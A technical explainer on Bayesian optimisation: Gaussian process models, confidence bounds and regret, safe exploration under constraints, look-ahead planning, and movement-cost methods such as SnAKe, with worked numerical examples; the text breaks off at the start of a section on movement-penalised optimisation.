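# Bayesian optimisation without a state, and its limits for safe sequential decisions

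## What is Bayesian optimisation, and what is a sequential decision problem?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the input that maximises an unknown function when each trial is slow or expensive. A chemist might use it to choose the settings of a reactor, or a machine-learning team to choose the learning rate of a neural network. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of the function's value at the chosen input. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input. In this report, a sequential decision problem is one where an action also changes the situation in which the next action takes place, as when a robot takes a step or a player makes a chess move.

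Harold Kushner published a version of Bayesian optimisation in 1964, and Jonas Močkus developed another in the 1970s. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, credits its wider use among engineers to Efficient Global Optimization, a 1998 algorithm by Jones and colleagues. Its use in machine learning surged after Snoek and colleagues applied it to the training of deep neural networks in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012). Google's internal optimisation service, Vizier, uses the method and has handled more than 70 million problems, according to a count cited by Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*.

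Bayesian optimisation suits only some problems. Frazier's list of favourable conditions includes a continuous function, at most about 20 input dimensions, no derivative information, and a budget of a few hundred trials. The set of allowed inputs should also be simple, typically a box with lower and upper limits on each setting.

The procedure is a short loop:

1. Try a few inputs spread over the allowed set.
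2. Fit a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to all the results.
3. Compute a score for the untried inputs from the model (the acquisition function) and find the input with the highest score. This is cheap, because it involves no new trial.
4. Query that input, meaning try it once and record the noisy measurement. Then go back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, Stenger and colleagues recommend returning the queried input with the best *predicted* value, because the best measured value may just be a lucky measurement.

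### The model: Gaussian process regression

Call the unknown objective f. A query at input xᵢ returns yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise has variance λ. Under a Gaussian process, the values of f at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two things fix that distribution: a mean function, which most users set to zero after centring their data, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Informally, the kernel measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

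k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

This kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. Functions drawn from this model are extremely smooth, so users who expect a rougher function often choose a Matérn kernel instead.

After n queries the model is still a Gaussian process, now with this mean and variance at each input x:

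μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

Here yₙ is the list of measurements, kₙ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past query, Kₙ is the table of kernel values between the past queries, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its original value, k(x, x), minus the reduction due to the queries. The second formula does not contain yₙ, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the remaining uncertainty depends only on where the queries were made.

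One update is small enough to do by hand. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the example of finding the warmest place in a building by switching on temperature sensors one at a time. Take a single corridor. Let f(x) be the number of degrees by which position x is warmer than the building's average, with prior mean 0, prior variance 1, a length scale of one metre and λ = 0.25. One sensor, at the door (x = 0), reads 2 degrees. With a single observation the matrix Kₙ + λI is just the number 1.25, so the formulas collapse to

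μ(x) = 1.6 · k(x, 0) and σ²(x) = 1 − 0.8 · k(x, 0)².

| Distance from the door | k(x, 0) | Mean μ | Std. deviation σ | μ − 2σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 m | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 2.64 |
| 1 m | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.84 | −0.71 | 2.65 |
| 2 m | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.99 | −1.77 | 2.20 |
| 3 m | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

At the door, the model predicts 1.6 rather than 2 because it treats part of the reading as noise. The reading still affects the prediction considerably half a metre away, but has almost no effect three metres away.

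### Confidence bounds and the choice of the next query

The last two columns are confidence bounds, a lower value l and an upper value u between which f should lie:

l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The multiplier β sets how conservative the bounds are. The table uses β = 2, close to the 1.96 that gives a 95% interval at a single input if the model is right.

Srinivas and colleagues analysed the upper-confidence-bound rule, which queries the input with the highest upper bound u. (They write √β where this text has β.) A simpler rule that queries where the mean is highest tends to get stuck on a local peak, and one that queries where uncertainty is greatest uses trials on places that have no chance of being the maximum. The upper bound is high if either the mean or the uncertainty is high. In the corridor it peaks at 2.68, about 0.77 metres from the door, so the next query goes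 there. That point is far enough from the warm reading to provide new information but close enough for the reading to raise the predicted mean.

Other acquisition functions trade the same two things differently. Kushner's *probability of improvement* is the chance that an input beats the best value so far. Močkus's *expected improvement* also counts by how much. With f⁺ as the value to beat and z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/σ(x), it has the closed form

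EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the corridor, with f⁺ set to the best predicted mean of 1.6, this score is highest at the door itself, so the next query would repeat the first. That is an odd choice with a cause: the formula treats a query as if it revealed f exactly, and Stenger and colleagues warn against using the standard version on noisy measurements (many roboticists do so anyway, apparently without disaster). There are also scores based on information theory, and Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the model and queries its peak.

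Which score works best is unsettled. Stenger and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten simulated controllers in which expected improvement and an information-theoretic score did about equally well and the upper-confidence-bound rule did slightly worse. The appeal of the upper-confidence-bound rule is theoretical, because the bounds used to choose the query also support a proof about performance, and a safety guarantee needs a lower bound l.

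### Regret, the norm bound and information capacity

The usual yardstick in those proofs is regret, the value lost by not knowing the best input x\* from the start. Over n rounds the cumulative regret is

Rₙ = Σₜ [f(x\*) − f(xₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, n.

If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The function's value at the best input queried so far falls short of the maximum by at most that average.

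When the confidence bounds hold at every input in every round, Srinivas and colleagues can bound the regret in a few steps. The true maximum f(x\*) is at most u(x\*), which is at most u(xₜ) because xₜ has the highest upper bound. Since f(xₜ) is at least l(xₜ), the regret of round t is at most u(xₜ) − l(xₜ), or 2βσ(xₜ). A query can therefore have large regret only at an input where the model was still uncertain, and making the query reduces that uncertainty. The rest of the proof has to show that repeated queries eventually use up the uncertainty.

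That is the job of information capacity, which the literature calls maximum information gain:

γₙ = the maximum, over all choices of n inputs, of ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ)

The maximum information gain, γₙ, is the most that n measurements can reveal about f under the model. Iwazaki (2025) shows in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* that measuring one spot n times yields ½ ln(1 + n/λ). With the corridor's λ = 0.25, ten readings at the door give 1.86 nats of information, while ten readings at spots too far apart to be correlated would give 8.05. A corridor of fixed length has room for a limited number of uncorrelated spots, so the growth of γₙ must eventually slow. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₙ grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1). For the rougher Matérn kernels, the known bounds grow like a power of n, because each measurement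 of a rough function reveals less about the values nearby and leaves more for later measurements to reveal.

Together, these give a regret of at most order β√(nγₙ). Srinivas and colleagues used this bound to prove the first guarantees of vanishing average regret for the common kernels. They also tested the rule on recorded data from 46 temperature sensors in an office building and 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway. It did about as well as the established scores, which had no such guarantee.

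All of this depends on the bounds being true, which requires an assumption that limits how irregular f can be. One option is to assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The other, used in most work on safety, is to treat f as fixed and assume an upper limit B on its norm, which measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel.

The norm is easiest to see on functions built from kernel bumps. If f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), then

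‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

a formula that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, extend to the whole class of functions belonging to the kernel. Take one positive and one negative bump, scaled so that f is +1 at one point and −1 at another. With ℓ = 1 and the points two metres apart, the norm is 1.52. At one metre it is 2.25, and at half a metre 4.13. The height of the swing is the same each time, and only its steepness has changed. Assuming ‖f‖ ≤ B therefore rules out swings that are too sharp. It also caps f itself, at B, for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1.

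Kanagawa and colleagues also explain why B belongs in the width of the bounds. With noise-free data, σ(x) is exactly the worst error that the prediction μ(x) can make over all functions of norm 1. For functions of norm up to B the worst error is Bσ(x). Noise then adds a second term. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, use

β = B + ρ √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where ρ limits the size of the noise, γ is the information capacity for the queries made so far, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail somewhere, at some point in the whole run. For B = 2, ρ = 0.5, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, this gives β ≈ 4.1, about twice the textbook 1.96. The earlier formula from Srinivas and colleagues, with the same B, γ and δ, gives about 470 in round ten. A multiplier of that size is a tool for proofs and not a setting anyone would run.

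Even their milder formula, for functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, gave wider intervals than necessary. On synthetic functions, their algorithm did better after they divided the squared multiplier by five. In plain optimisation this change is harmless, because at worst it wastes some queries. But when l(x) has to certify that an input is safe, an interval that is too narrow could certify an unsafe one.

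A function drawn from a Gaussian process with one of these kernels has infinite norm with probability one, so a proof under one of the two assumptions about f does not carry over to the other. However, Kanagawa and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, such a draw belongs to a slightly larger class of slightly rougher functions. The user also does not know B. Srinivas and colleagues note that one can guess it and keep doubling the guess. This works for regret but looks much less attractive for safety, because an early guess that is too low produces false certificates.

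Theorists have since tightened the regret bounds. For functions of bounded norm, the best algorithms known have regret of order √(nγₙ), according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025). For functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, Iwazaki proved that the original rule with a squared-exponential kernel has regret of order √(n ln² n) in any dimension, though the hidden constants depend on the dimension. The regret is this low because queries concentrate around the maximum as the search continues, yielding far less information than γₙ allows for.

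### Markov decision processes and bandits

Nothing so far has a location, a fuel level or a speed in it. The standard way to add one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

- a set of states, where a state is the physical situation of the agent;
- for each state s, a set of actions A(s) available there;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a) is the next state after action a in state s (in general T gives probabilities for the next state, but in many of the problems below it gives a single state);
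- a reward r for each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The horizon N is the number of steps over which reward is added up. The aim is to find a policy with the highest total reward.

Suppose a robot stands in the first of five rooms in a row. In each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring room, so T(1, right) = 2, T(2, right) = 3, and so on. A step that ends in room 1 earns 1, a step that ends in room 5 earns 10, and any other step earns nothing. With a horizon of three steps, the best policy is to stay and collect 3, because room 5 is out of reach. With four steps, the best policy is to walk to room 5, earning 0, 0, 0 and then 10. A rule that compares only the next step's rewards would never leave room 1, however long the horizon.

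Suppose instead that each room has a fixed device, and the operator can switch on any one of them in each round for the same rewards. An operator who knows the rewards picks room 5 every time and collects 40 in four rounds. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because it resembles a gambler choosing which of several machines with unknown payouts to play in each round. It is an MDP with a single state, so T always leads back to that state. A bandit problem is difficult because the rewards are unknown, but an MDP is difficult even when everything is known, because the benefit of a good action may come only through the states it leads to.

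Standard Bayesian optimisation treats optimisation as a bandit problem. The inputs are the arms, and the kernel determines how much pulling one arm reveals about nearby arms. Every input is available in every round, and a query changes nothing except the data. When Bayesian optimisation is described as "sequential", this means only that the queries come one after another.

### Constraints on the answer and constraints on every trial

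Many problems have a second unknown function, q, which must stay at or above a threshold h. For example, q might be the margin by which a reactor stays below its critical temperature. (Engineers often write such constraints as upper limits, which can be converted to this form by changing the sign.) Stenger and colleagues separate two demands that earlier surveys tended to treat as one.

In *constrained* Bayesian optimisation, only the final answer has to satisfy q ≥ h, and violations during the search are acceptable. Someone tuning a simulated machine for low energy use might require that it still follow its target path closely, since otherwise it would use the least energy by doing nothing. Trying a few settings that fail this requirement wastes only computer time. A common method fits a second Gaussian process to q and multiplies the expected improvement at each input by the probability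 that the input satisfies the constraint. This method can still choose an input with a 40% chance of violating the constraint if the expected improvement there is large enough.

In *safe* Bayesian optimisation the constraint applies during learning:

q(xₜ) ≥ h for every query t = 1, 2, 3, …

A reactor that overheats on trial seven is ruined, even if a later trial would have found good settings. A variant with a failure budget permits a limited number of safety violations during the search, rather than forbidding them all or allowing any number.

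Because q is unknown, no algorithm can meet the stricter demand with certainty. The guarantees hold with high probability and rely on the lower confidence bound on q. They also require a safe seed, which is a set of inputs known to be safe before learning starts, because without a seed or any data the learner can't tell whether its first trial is safe.

In an MDP, the constraint applies to the states an agent passes through as well as those it measures. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study an agent, such as a rover on unmapped terrain, that knows T but not q, and they require q ≥ h in every state the agent visits. They count movement steps separately from measurements, and there are typically many more steps. To take one reading from a distant crater, a rover may have to cross dozens of states, each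 of which must satisfy the constraint.

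## In what sense does Bayesian optimisation treat each query independently?

Each query in Bayesian optimisation depends on all the earlier measurements, through the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, so the queries are not statistically independent. In the corridor example, after a reading of 2 degrees at the door, the rule picked a spot 0.77 metres away for the next query. If the sensor had read −2, the same rule would have picked the far end of the corridor. The measurements are also correlated, with only the noise independent from one query to the next. Under the model, a warm reading at the door makes a warm reading half a metre away more likely.

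What does not depend on history is the problem itself. Three things stay the same whatever the learner has queried so far:

1. The available inputs. The learner can query any input in the allowed set in any round.
2. The value of each input. f(x) is the same number in round 50 as in round 1, so two measurements at the same x differ only by noise.
3. The condition of the system. A query leaves the system as it was and adds one entry to the data set.

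Some problems meet these conditions without any effort. Switching on a temperature sensor does not change the building's temperature, and a machine-learning team that tries a new learning rate starts again from fresh weights. In a laboratory, someone usually has to reset the equipment between trials, for example by emptying and cooling a reactor, and that is not always practical. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) describes flow reactors that produce a continuous stream of measurements, but only if the operator changes the settings slowly and smoothly. Standard Bayesian optimisation could require a jump from one end of the range to the other, which such a reactor can't make.

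When a query changes the system's condition, this usually matters because it alters which options are available or what they are worth. A robot that has taken a step can reach different rooms, for example, and a worn catalyst gives a lower yield at the same settings.

### The graph of allowed moves

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) represents the available choices as a directed graph. Each node is a decision, and an edge runs from x to x′ if the agent may evaluate x′ immediately after x. In standard Bayesian optimisation, the graph is fully connected. In a deterministic MDP, the nodes are states and the edges are transitions. The paper's algorithm, GoOSE, works on both kinds of graph.

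The five rooms from the earlier example show how much the edges matter. An operator who can switch on any of five devices in each round has 25 edges, counting the loop from each device to itself, and 625 possible sequences of four queries. The robot can only stay or move to a neighbouring room, so it has 13 edges. Starting in room 1, it has 35 possible sequences of four steps, and only one reaches room 5.

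The graph describes only availability. It does not show whether f changes over time, and it assumes that a move always succeeds. If the robot sometimes slips and ends up in the wrong room, the transition probabilities of a general MDP have to replace the graph.

### Does the order of the queries matter?

For a fixed kernel and noise level, the final posterior depends on which points the learner measured and what the readings were, but not on their order. This follows from the formulas for the mean and variance. Reordering the queries multiplies both kₙ(x) and yₙ by a permutation matrix P, and turns Kₙ into PKₙPᵀ. Since PᵀP = I, the permutations cancel:

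(Pkₙ)ᵀ (P(Kₙ + λI)Pᵀ)⁻¹ (Pyₙ) = kₙᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

The same cancellation works for the variance.

Suppose we take two readings in the corridor, 2 degrees at the door and 1 degree at one metre. With only the door reading, the model predicts 1.41 degrees at half a metre. With only the one-metre reading, it predicts 0.71. With both readings, it predicts 1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.40, regardless of which reading came first.

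Order still affects which points the learner ends up measuring, since it makes each choice with only part of the data. It can also affect the confidence bounds. Turchetta and colleagues keep the tightest bounds seen so far:

lₜ(x) = max(lₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x))

uₜ(x) = min(uₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x))

With β = 2, the running upper bound at the half-metre mark ends at 2.23 if the door reading is taken first and at 1.93 if the one-metre reading is taken first. Both bounds are valid as long as every interval along the way was valid. This construction helps with safety because a lower bound never falls, so a point certified as safe stays certified even if a later reading is low.

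The order of measurements still doesn't affect the posterior when the agent has to move. Folch and colleagues measure progress by the remaining uncertainty about which input is best, and note that this depends on the states visited, not their order. Movement limits determine which sets of measurements are feasible, but they don't change the information a given set provides.

### The data set as a state

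A bandit problem has only one physical state, but the learner's knowledge changes with every query. An ideal learner would plan for that by working out how each possible reading would change its later choices, and picking the query that leads to the best result once the budget runs out.

Let D be the data so far, and let Vₙ(D) be the expected final result with n queries left and the best possible choices from here on. With no queries left, V₀(D) is the best value in the data (ignoring noise, for simplicity). For n ≥ 1,

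Vₙ(D) = max over x of E[ Vₙ₋₁(D ∪ {(x, y)}) ],

where the expectation is over the reading y that the current model predicts at x. Lam, Willcox and Wolpert, in *Bayesian Optimization with a Finite Budget* (2016), set this up as a dynamic programme. The data set is the state, the next input is the action, and the unknown reading supplies the randomness. In a general dynamic programme the available actions depend on the state. Here they are always the whole input space.

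With a single query left, the best choice is the input with the highest expected improvement. Using expected improvement at every step therefore treats each query as if it were the last. *Towards Gaussian Process-based Optimization with Finite Time Horizon* (Ginsbourger and Le Riche, 2010) shows by counterexample that this is suboptimal.

An even simpler case, with invented numbers and no noise, shows why. The best value so far is 0, and two queries remain. Input A is certain to give 3. Either input C gives 5 and input D gives −5, or the reverse, with equal probability.

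- The expected improvement is 3 for A and 2.5 for C or D, so the greedy rule picks A. Its last query then goes to C or D, and the final result is 5 or 3 with equal chances, which averages 4.
- A learner that plans ahead starts with C. If C gives 5, it is done. If C gives −5, then D must give 5, and the last query collects it. The final result is always 5.

The greedy rule loses a point because expected improvement gives C no credit for what a bad reading there would reveal about D.

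A physical state s adds a second thing for the learner to keep track of. Suppose the agent takes an action a from the set A(s), moves to s′ = T(s, a), and takes a reading there. The recursion becomes

Vₙ(D, s) = max over a in A(s) of E[ Vₙ₋₁(D ∪ {(s′, y)}, s′) ], with s′ = T(s, a).

Each action now adds an entry to the data and sets the starting point for the next move. If every state is one step from every other, the agent has the same choices in every state. Then V no longer depends on s, and this recursion reduces to the one for Bayesian optimisation.

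### Why a greedy rule often works without a state

If the next query can go anywhere, a poor choice usually uses up only one query. In the next round, the learner can still query the input it passed over, under the same conditions, and it has one more measurement to guide it. This is why a learner can look only one step ahead, using a rule such as the upper-confidence-bound rule, and still have a long-run guarantee.

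The regret proof by Srinivas and colleagues relies on every input being available at each query. It uses the inequality u(x\*) ≤ u(xₜ), which holds because xₜ has the highest upper bound of all inputs. The inequality may not hold for an agent that can choose only among the neighbours of its current input.

Suppose the robot in room 1 has measured rooms 1 to 4 fairly accurately but has never visited room 5. Its upper bounds are 1.1 for room 1, 0.1 for rooms 2, 3 and 4, and 10 for room 5. Without movement limits, the upper-confidence-bound rule would query room 5 at once. If the rule can compare only the rooms within one step, it chooses room 1 over room 2, and the robot stays put. Further readings in room 1 bring its upper bound down towards the true value of 1, still above 0.1, so the robot never leaves. If room 5's true value is 10, then over N steps (for N of at least 4) the robot collects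 9N − 30 less than it would by walking there. The average loss per step approaches 9 rather than zero.

The robot in that example could still reverse its choice. Folch and colleagues also consider a vehicle that searches for pollution in a river and has to follow the current. Once it has taken one branch, it can't go back to sample the other, however promising the other starts to look. A greedy choice would use up only one query in standard Bayesian optimisation, but here it also permanently removes part of the search space.

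Greedy rules can still be useful for moving agents when moves are reversible and the budget is large compared with the distances, because a detour then wastes little more than a few steps. Otherwise, the agent has to compare routes or policies instead of single inputs, which is planning under movement limits.

### What does looking further ahead gain?

Nobody can solve the recursion for Vₙ(D) exactly in a realistic problem, because each additional step puts another maximisation inside another expectation, and the data set can take a continuum of values. Look-ahead methods approximate the solution.

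Lam and colleagues used rollout, which scores a candidate input by simulating a reading there, updating the model, and simulating several more queries. Those later queries follow a fixed rule rather than being chosen optimally. The rule is expected improvement until the last simulated query, and the best predicted mean after that. This removes the nested maximisations but leaves the nested expectations. With m simulated readings per step and a horizon of h steps, each score takes on the order of mʰ runs of the rule, which is 243 for three readings and five steps.

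Lam and colleagues tested rollout on 24 random functions in two dimensions, with ten starting points for each and a budget of 15 queries. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the search achieved. Expected improvement averaged 0.762, and the 16 versions of rollout averaged between 0.767 and 0.842. Looking further ahead did not reliably improve the score. With no discounting of later rewards, horizons of two, three, four and five steps scored 0.818, 0.793, 0.842 and 0.812. The conditions also favoured look-ahead, because the algorithms used the same kernel that had generated the functions. Results were more mixed on four standard test functions. On one, the six-hump camel function, expected improvement had a higher average than all four versions of rollout tested.

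*Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the later choices at least approximately optimal. Its method builds a tree of simulated futures. For a four-step look-ahead, it simulates ten readings for the first query, five for each possible second query, and three for each possible third. That tree contains 1 + 10 + 50 + 150 = 211 inputs to choose. The method optimises all 211 at once instead of solving the nested problems separately. It then uses only the first input, as the other 210 are plans for readings that have not happened yet.

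Jiang and colleagues compared depths on nine synthetic functions that an earlier paper had selected for being hard, with 100 runs per function:

| Method | Average score | Seconds to choose a query |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement (one step) | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four steps, one simulated reading per step | 0.761 | 17.5 |
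| Twelve steps, later queries fixed as a batch | 0.763 | 15.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the second step, and each step after that multiplies the computing time by about five. If that continued, a ten-step tree would need around 36 days to choose one query. A chemist whose experiment takes a day can easily wait three minutes for the next query, but that is a long wait for someone whose simulation takes ten seconds.

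The averages also hide a lot of variation between functions. Two closely related ones, the Shekel functions, account for about 70% of the total gain from looking ahead two steps instead of one. On the eggholder function, expected improvement beat the two-, three- and four-step trees.

Surprisingly, the methods in the last two rows match the full four-step tree in less than a tenth of the time, even though both use a crude picture of the future. Most of the benefit may come from taking later queries into account at all, and little from working out a separate response to every possible reading. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the simpler scores are easier to optimise. They also could not determine why the full trees stopped improving. The larger trees may have been harder to optimise, or deeper plans may rely more on an imperfect model.

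*Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes approximating the optimal query as infeasible with current methods when more than a few steps remain. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning, which moves much of the computation into training. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists reinforcement learning among the current approaches to multi-step look-ahead.

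This is a serious limit for an agent that moves, because looking three steps ahead does not help a robot whose goal is four rooms away. Folch and colleagues plan more than a hundred steps ahead by leaving the data set out of the state. Their planner tracks the agent's position, treats the current model as fixed while it plans, and replans when new readings arrive.

### Conditions that change on their own

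Between the stateless setting and a full MDP lie problems where conditions do change, but not because of anything the agent does.

In contextual Bayesian optimisation, each round begins with information the agent can't control, called the context, and the agent then chooses an action. Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2011), give the example of choosing an advertisement for a particular user. They fit one Gaussian process to contexts and actions together, so f becomes f(z, x), where z is the context and x is the action. A simple kernel multiplies a similarity between contexts by a similarity between actions. In the corridor, z could be the weather outside. A reading would then count almost fully on days with similar weather and hardly at all on days with very different weather.

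The CGP-UCB rule picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound for the current context. In tests on vaccine design and sensor management, it did better than methods that ignored the context or used it naively.

The context could take the place of the state s in the recursion, but the agent's action does not affect which context comes next. The agent therefore has no reason to accept a worse result now to reach a better context later, and the only lasting effect of its choice is the new measurement. It does lose some control over what it learns, since a shop that wants to know how its evening customers behave, for example, has to wait until evening.

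Time-varying Bayesian optimisation drops the assumption that f stays fixed. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model the drift as

fₜ₊₁(x) = √(1 − ε) · fₜ(x) + √ε · gₜ₊₁(x),

where each g is a fresh random function from the same Gaussian process and ε, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change. The function drifts in the same way whatever the agent queries. In the model, this multiplies the kernel between two measurements by (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2), where t and t′ are the rounds in which they took place.

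Old readings therefore have less influence as time passes. With ε = 0.1 and no further readings, the corridor model's prediction at the door falls from 1.6 to 0.56 over twenty rounds, and its standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.95, nearly its value before any readings. The posterior now depends on when each measurement was taken as well as where. If each entry in the data set includes its time, though, the order in which the entries are listed still doesn't affect the posterior.

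Bogunovic and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently smooth kernels, drift makes any algorithm's expected regret over T rounds at least of order Tε, so the average loss per round can't shrink to zero. This holds even for a learner that sees the whole function after every round, because the maximum keeps moving. They compared discarding all the data at regular intervals with gradually reducing the weight of old data, as in the formula above. Both did much better than the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives old and new readings equal weight, and reducing the weight gradually worked better than discarding.

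Their guarantee for gradual fading required the multiplier on the uncertainty to keep growing over time. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) showed that a constant multiplier is enough. For the squared-exponential kernel, its bound on the expected average regret is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is still far from the lower limit of order ε. At ε = 0.0001, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.0001 before constants, so the theory only loosely bounds how well a learner can track a slowly drifting function.

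Two older bandit models, which Bogunovic and colleagues mention, show when a state is needed again. In a *restless* bandit, every arm changes in every round, while in a *rested* bandit, only the arm that the player pulls changes. A catalyst that degrades with age, whether or not it is used, is a restless problem, and the operator can only track the change. If the catalyst wears out through use, each trial uses up some of it, so the operator has a reason to save it for the settings that matter most.

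## How can Bayesian optimisation plan when moves are limited or costly?

Suppose an agent searches a line of 100 positions for the highest value of f, and the data so far show a promising peak at each end. The upper-confidence-bound rule tends to alternate between the two, because each reading at one end lowers the upper bound there until the other end's is higher. In the stateless setting, ten alternations take ten queries. If the agent starts at position 1 and moves one position at a time, each crossing takes 99 moves, so the same ten queries require 990 moves.

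The agent could instead take five readings at position 1, cross once, and take the other five at position 100. The posterior does not depend on the order of the readings, so this gives the same information for 99 moves. However, the agent commits to all five readings at position 1 before it learns anything new about position 100. An early reading there might have shown that the first peak was worth only two readings.

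Moving can take energy or time, or some moves can be impossible. In the first case, the agent can still query any input next, so the graph of allowed moves keeps all its edges, and each edge is weighted by the energy or time it takes. In the second case, some edges are missing, and the agent has to pass through other states to reach its target. On the line, the second case can be treated as the first, because an agent limited to one position per move needs n moves to reach a target n positions away. This does not work in a river where the current is too strong for the agent to return upstream, however much energy or time it uses.

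### Pricing one query at a time

A simple way to handle costs is to divide each input's score by the cost of getting there. Folch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SnAKe*, test a version of this based on expected improvement:

score(x) = EI(x) / (c₀ + C(xₜ₋₁, x))

Here C is the known cost of moving from the last input to x, and c₀ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero when the agent stays where it is.

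The choice of c₀ can determine whether the agent moves. Suppose the agent is at position 1, where the expected improvement is 0.05, and the expected improvement at position 100 is 2. With c₀ = 1, the scores are 0.05 and 0.02, so the agent stays, even though the expected improvement at position 100 is forty times as large. With c₀ = 10, the scores are 0.005 and 0.018, so it moves to position 100. There is no obvious way to choose between these values. The rule also counts the full distance against the first reading at the far end, although the agent could take five readings there after a single crossing.

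### SnAKe: ordering a whole batch of queries

SnAKe avoids both problems by choosing many queries first and putting them in order afterwards. Its authors had a droplet reactor in mind, in which a large change of temperature makes measurements unreliable until the system settles, and results arrive only when the droplets leave the reactor. With a budget of N queries, the algorithm repeats these steps whenever new readings arrive:

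1. Use Thompson sampling N times to draw N points from the current model. Most of these points fall in promising areas, and some fall in unexplored ones.
2. For each query already made, delete one point. Delete the nearest point if it lies within a distance ε of the query, and a random point otherwise.
3. Find a short route from the current input through all the remaining points. This is the travelling salesman problem, which SnAKe solves approximately.
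4. Follow the route until further readings arrive.

Because the route covers the rest of the budget, a late result never leaves the agent without a next query.

The deletion step keeps the agent from getting stuck at the near end. Suppose the algorithm instead drew as many new points as it had queries left. On the line, with two equally promising ends, each point has a probability of about 0.5 of landing at the near end, and the route visits near points first. The agent leaves at once only if none of the k new points lands there, which has probability 0.5ᵏ. That is 1 in 512 with nine queries left and 1 in 4 with two left. A larger budget doesn't help, because the agent would still leave only when one or two queries remained.

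With deletion, each query at the near end removes one of the roughly N/2 points that land there, so the agent moves on after about half its budget. In general, it makes about pN queries at a local peak, where p is the probability that a sampled point lands near that peak. In one of Folch and colleagues' examples, p was about 0.74, and the search left the local peak after about 74 queries, as predicted. They offer this argument as intuition and do not prove a regret bound.

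SnAKe uses movement costs only to order its queries, so doubling every cost leaves the route unchanged. The user therefore doesn't have to decide how much fuel a unit of f is worth. However, SnAKe will plan a trip to a distant peak no matter how high the cost of getting there.

On a simulated chemical reactor with four settings, SnAKe made predictions about as good as those of standard Bayesian optimisation at 45–55% of the movement cost. This cost was mostly the time the reactor needs to settle. Because several settings can change at once, the settling time depends only on the slowest one.

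Folch and colleagues also simulated a boat looking for the worst contamination in Lake Ypacarai in Paraguay, with fuel for about 100 km. They used three artificial contamination maps and ran each method ten times per map:

| Method | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated expected improvement | 0.475 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Expected improvement per unit cost | 0.249 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| SnAKe | 0.074 | 0.109 | 0.036 |

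The numbers are average regret in thousandths, so all three methods came close to the maximum. The standard deviations are often as large as the averages, and SnAKe has a fairly clear advantage only on the first map. It did poorly on a ten-dimensional test function and was unremarkable with small budgets, because it needs enough points to fill the search space.

### Movement costs when the best input keeps changing

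If f is fixed, an agent can stop moving once it has found the peak. When the peak itself moves, the resources used by moving become a permanent problem. For example, an airborne wind turbine, which flies without a tower, generates the most power at an altitude that varies with the wind, but changing altitude takes energy.

Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *Movement Penalized Bayesian Optimization with Application to Wind Energy Systems*, seek to minimise the total cost over N rounds:

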